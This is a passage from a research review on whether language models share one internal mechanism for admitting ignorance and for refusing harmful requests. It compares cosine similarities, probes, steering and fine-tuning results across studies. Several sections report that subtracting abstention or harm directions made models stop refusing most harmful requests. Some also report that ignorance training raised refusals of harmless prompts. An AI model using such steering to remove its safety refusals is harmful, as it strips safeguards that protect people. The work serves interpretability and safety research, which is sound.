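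The larger loss seems to occur when the model combines its signals. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the identified components, and it was right 81.4% of the time, against 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A classifier trained on the same number of other components did no better than the margin. Mistaken abstentions fell to 12.7%, which implies that the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only to about 25%, and by that estimate d′ rose to about 1.8. The classifier also beat the margin on two new datasets, by 6.9 points on average, so it had not just learned the style of its training questions.

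Removing the answering components reduced AUROC by 0.17, while removing the abstaining ones reduced it by 0.03. Most of the information about answerability therefore seems to lie in the components that push the model to answer. This fits the idea that the model declines by default and knowledge overrides that default. But the unanswerable questions were ones that no one could answer or that the supplied text did not answer, so the experiment does not show how well models detect gaps in their own memory.

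### Two comparisons with opposite results

None of this work compares ignorance with harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, did so with 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic. One worked example asks for four phone numbers:

- a character in a novel, which the model cannot know
- a named woman in the user's apartment building, which would invade her privacy
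- the Library of Congress, the harmless control for the character
- the building's management office, the harmless control for the neighbour

For each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the prompts the model should decline, which gave one vector for ignorance and one for harm. They did this in three models and in versions of each that they had trained further, first to admit ignorance and then to refuse harmful requests. At the layer where the two vectors were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

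Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of each arrow's length lies along a common direction. This follows from the cosine similarity, so it isn't separate evidence. If two arrows of length 1 have a cosine similarity of s, each extends √((1 + s)/2) along the direction midway between them, which is 0.92 when s is 0.70.

Son and colleagues also trained a probe to separate harmful requests from their controls, and it separated unknown-answer questions from theirs with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on unknown-answer questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared signal.

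The ignorance probe may instead have learned to detect invented names, which could explain its roughly 95% accuracy on its own kind of prompt but would not help it detect harm. Its threshold could also be a problem, since one set to catch invented names might put nearly every harmful request about a real person on the "answer" side. Reporting AUROC for the transfer would show whether the direction failed or only the threshold.

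The directions for the two kinds of refusal diverged in the last few layers. In those layers, what the directions shared favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between them separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues describe this as the model committing to a refusal and then specifying the reason. But the late divergence may instead reflect the explanation the model is about to write, because a model must detect an unfamiliar name or a harmful aim before either can make it refuse. Ferrando and colleagues found features for unfamiliar names in middle layers.

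Aaliyan reached the opposite conclusion in the 2026 workshop paper *Two Refusals or One?*. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the directions for safety refusal and for ignorance averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. Removing the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, while admissions of ignorance went from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance.

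This result shows that the model can still admit ignorance after losing most of its safety refusals. The experiment could not properly test the reverse, whether safety refusals survive the loss of "I don't know", because removing the ignorance direction had only a weak effect. A probe separated the two kinds of knowledge question perfectly, so the model had the information but did not depend on this one direction to use it.

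Lim and colleagues found intermediate similarity between the directions for unanswerable questions and for safety refusal. They computed separate directions for questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises, then extracted the component that the three had most in common. Its cosine similarity with the safety-refusal direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across their three main models. The three directions for unanswerable questions had similarities of only 0.24 to 0.57 with one another, so even different reasons for not knowing don't produce a single direction.

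### How the designs could produce both results

The choice of model explains little of the disagreement, because the results in the table come from identical or closely related models. Son and colleagues used Llama 3 and the others used Llama 3.1, but all used the same version of Gemma.

| Study | Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, best-aligned layer | 0.79 | 0.71 |
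| Lim and colleagues, layer chosen for steering | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Aaliyan, highest of any layer for Llama, top safety layer for Gemma | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The choice of layer matters somewhat, because Son and colleagues reported the layer with the highest similarity, while Aaliyan's headline figure is an average. But Aaliyan's highest value at any layer of Llama is still far below 0.79. The difference probably comes mainly from the prompts.

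A small calculation shows how prompts could have this effect. Suppose each arrow has a part for the decision to decline, which is the same in both, and a part for its own reason, which is either ignorance or harm. The arrows may also contain differences between the prompts that have nothing to do with declining. If all these parts are at right angles, the cosine similarity is

(decision² + shared difference²) / (decision² + reason² + shared difference² + unshared difference²)

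The lengths below are invented.

| What the prompts contribute | Decision | Reason | Shared difference | Unshared difference | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated differences in topic and style | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 |
| The same extra difference in both arrows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Nothing extra, but the model firmly declines every prompt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

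A model with the same shared decision in the first three rows could therefore produce a similarity near either published extreme. A high similarity could also come from a strong decision to decline or from an unrelated difference that both arrows contain.

Itai and colleagues reduced differences in topic and style by changing only part of each prompt. For ignorance, they replaced a real name with a fictional one, and for harm, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one. In Qwen3-4B, the similarity between the ignorance arrow and the harm arrow was only 0.19, measured at the layer where each had the most effect. So matching prompts within each kind of refusal is not enough to produce the high similarity that Son and colleagues found.

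Itai and colleagues also computed directions from unmatched prompts and found that the directions steered the model less effectively. They did not report how similar those directions were to each other, so the effect of matching on similarity is untested.

**Both arrows can contain the same extra difference.** Son and colleagues matched the two kinds of refusal to each other as well as to their controls. In the phone-number example, both controls replace a person with an institution, so both arrows include the change from institution to person. This may be common in the data, because the instructions for writing controls recommended public institutions for both kinds of refusal.

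The researchers ruled out a shared template as the explanation, because at every layer the two kinds of declined prompt were less similar to each other than their controls were. But subtracting the controls already removes the template. It does not remove any difference that the editing introduces into both pairs, and this check would not detect one. A second set of 125 examples derived from XSTest gave a similarity of 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B, which makes it less likely that the result depends on particular topics but does not rule out a repeated editing pattern.

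Matching the topics may also have made the ignorance prompts seem harmful. The topics included stalking, malware and weapons, and the ignorance prompts made much the same requests as the harmful ones, but about a fictional or unverifiable target. A model asked for a fictional character's phone number might decline for privacy reasons, as GPT-4 seems to have done on XSTest. Human reviewers confirmed that the intended reasons for refusal were distinct in a sample of the prompts, but the test on the models required only that they refuse, whatever reason they gave.

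Son and colleagues started with 269 sets of prompts and kept the 213 in which all six models declined both target prompts and answered both controls. This makes their directions contrast declining with answering as sharply as possible. Lim and colleagues computed their directions from all the unanswerable questions, including any that the model answered, which would weaken the part of each direction that reflects the decision to decline.

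Selection alone probably can't explain the gap, because the final filter removed only about a fifth of the sets. Recomputing the similarity with all 269 sets would measure the filter's effect, and the researchers already have the data.

Son and colleagues read activations at the end of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations cluster by whether the model will refuse. Two directions could agree there because the model is about to write "I'm sorry" in both cases. Lim and colleagues used the same position and found much less agreement, so position alone cannot explain why the results differ. It may strengthen the effect of selection, since activations there would reflect the coming refusal most consistently for prompts that the model always declines.

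The comparisons by model and layer are based on published measurements. The effects of a shared editing pattern, hidden harm, selection and a common plan are conjectures, and several may operate together.

### Pushing against one behaviour to see whether the other fails

Two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still affect the same behaviour, because later layers may combine them. Lim and colleagues tested this by computing their abstention direction from harmless questions only, then subtracting it while the models processed harmful requests. They repeated the test after removing the part of the direction that overlapped with the safety-refusal direction. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

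| Model | Unaltered | Abstention direction subtracted | Subtracted without the overlap | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 88% | 87% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | 72% | 40% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4% | 100% | 42% | 9% |

Not every response was harmful. In Qwen, for example, only 36% were. But in every model, a direction for admitting ignorance also helped control safety refusals. The overlap explains much of the effect in Qwen and Gemma and almost none of it in Llama. Two other models built on the same Llama base behaved similarly, failing to refuse 96% and 79% of harmful requests after the researchers removed the overlap.

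Adding the abstention direction also made models withhold ordinary replies to small talk, where they had no reason to claim ignorance. The direction may therefore represent a general reluctance to respond, even though the models usually cited missing information or false premises as their reason.

Itai and colleagues found that subtracting the harm direction from Qwen3-4B's activations reduced its admissions of ignorance, and that subtracting the ignorance direction weakened its refusals of harmful requests. In one case, the original model correctly did not recognise an invented film character. Without the harm direction, it named an actress who had supposedly played her. Subtracting a direction for ambiguous questions affected admissions of ignorance but barely affected safety refusals, so the link is not equally strong for every reason for declining.

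These results seem to contradict Aaliyan's, in which admissions of ignorance survived the loss of the safety direction, but the interventions differed. Aaliyan removed a direction, which leaves the activation neutral along it. Lim and colleagues and Itai and colleagues pushed activations the opposite way, and in Llama the push was about 65% as long as a typical activation. A model might keep admitting ignorance without any safety signal but stop when pushed strongly towards compliance. Pushes of the same size in random directions had little effect, so size alone does not explain the results. But nobody has compared removal and reversal using the same directions and prompts.

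### Whether training one behaviour changes the other

Training is a more practical test than editing activations because developers use it far more often to change models. Before choosing their final models, Son and colleagues trained some versions only to admit ignorance and others only to handle both harmful requests and harmless but sensitive ones. The table uses their results on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions and XSTest's harmless prompts, with accuracy calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

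| Model and training | TriviaQA questions declined | Accuracy on those answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 17% | 76% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, ignorance only | 40% | 86% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety only | 32% | 72% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ignorance only | 45% | 80% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety only | 40% | 66% | 20% |
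| Gemma-2-9B, original | 12% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ignorance only | 37% | 85% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, safety only | 42% | 78% | 80% |

Safety training made all three models decline more trivia questions, but they got little better at choosing which to decline. Llama's accuracy on the questions it still answered fell, Gemma's hardly changed, and Qwen's rose by 6 points, compared with 20 points after training to decline questions it couldn't answer. As with R-Tuning, the tendency to decline generalized more than the ability to choose which questions to decline. This would be expected if safety training strengthened a tendency to decline that both kinds of refusal share.

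Training on ignorance also made Llama and Qwen refuse many more harmless XSTest prompts, though Gemma refused fewer. Some of these changes may reflect general damage from training, since the versions of Llama and Gemma trained only on safety lost accuracy on exam questions. Son and colleagues also report that the original Llama refused only 21% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which is strangely low given that Lim and colleagues found 95% for the slightly newer Llama 3.1. Differences in how the researchers counted refusals may therefore affect other figures too.

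Other training can avoid this spillover. When Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B for ten steps on one question with a missing premise, its refusal rate on harmful requests rose only from 93.8% to 98.4%, and it refused none of the harmless sensitive requests in the test. The change from training it to admit ignorance was also nearly orthogonal to the change from safety-refusal training, with a cosine similarity of −0.03. But this training was a much smaller intervention than full fine-tuning.

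### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would separate the reason for declining from the decision to decline. Researchers could write questions about known and unknown subjects, along with harmful and harmless requests, and include controls that swap one person for another or one institution for another. Prompts that a model sometimes declines and sometimes answers would be especially useful, because the decision changes while the reason stays the same.

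If the vectors for ignorance and harm share a decision to decline, their similarity should be high for prompts that the model declines and low for equally harmful or unanswerable prompts that it answers. It should also be higher at the final token than at the end of the instruction. If the similarity comes from how the researchers edited the prompts, it should remain high even when the model answers, and it should also appear in the base model, which has not been trained to refuse.

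Researchers could then remove the common direction from the activations. Son and colleagues tested the effect on responses only by adding their directions. This shows that either direction can cause a refusal, but not that ordinary refusals depend on what the two have in common. If removing the common part stopped both refusals of harmful requests and "I don't know" answers, while removing the part specific to ignorance stopped only the "I don't know" answers, that would be strong evidence for a shared mechanism with separate triggers. If both behaviours survived removal of the common direction, that direction would be a by-product of how the prompts were chosen or of refusals beginning with similar words.
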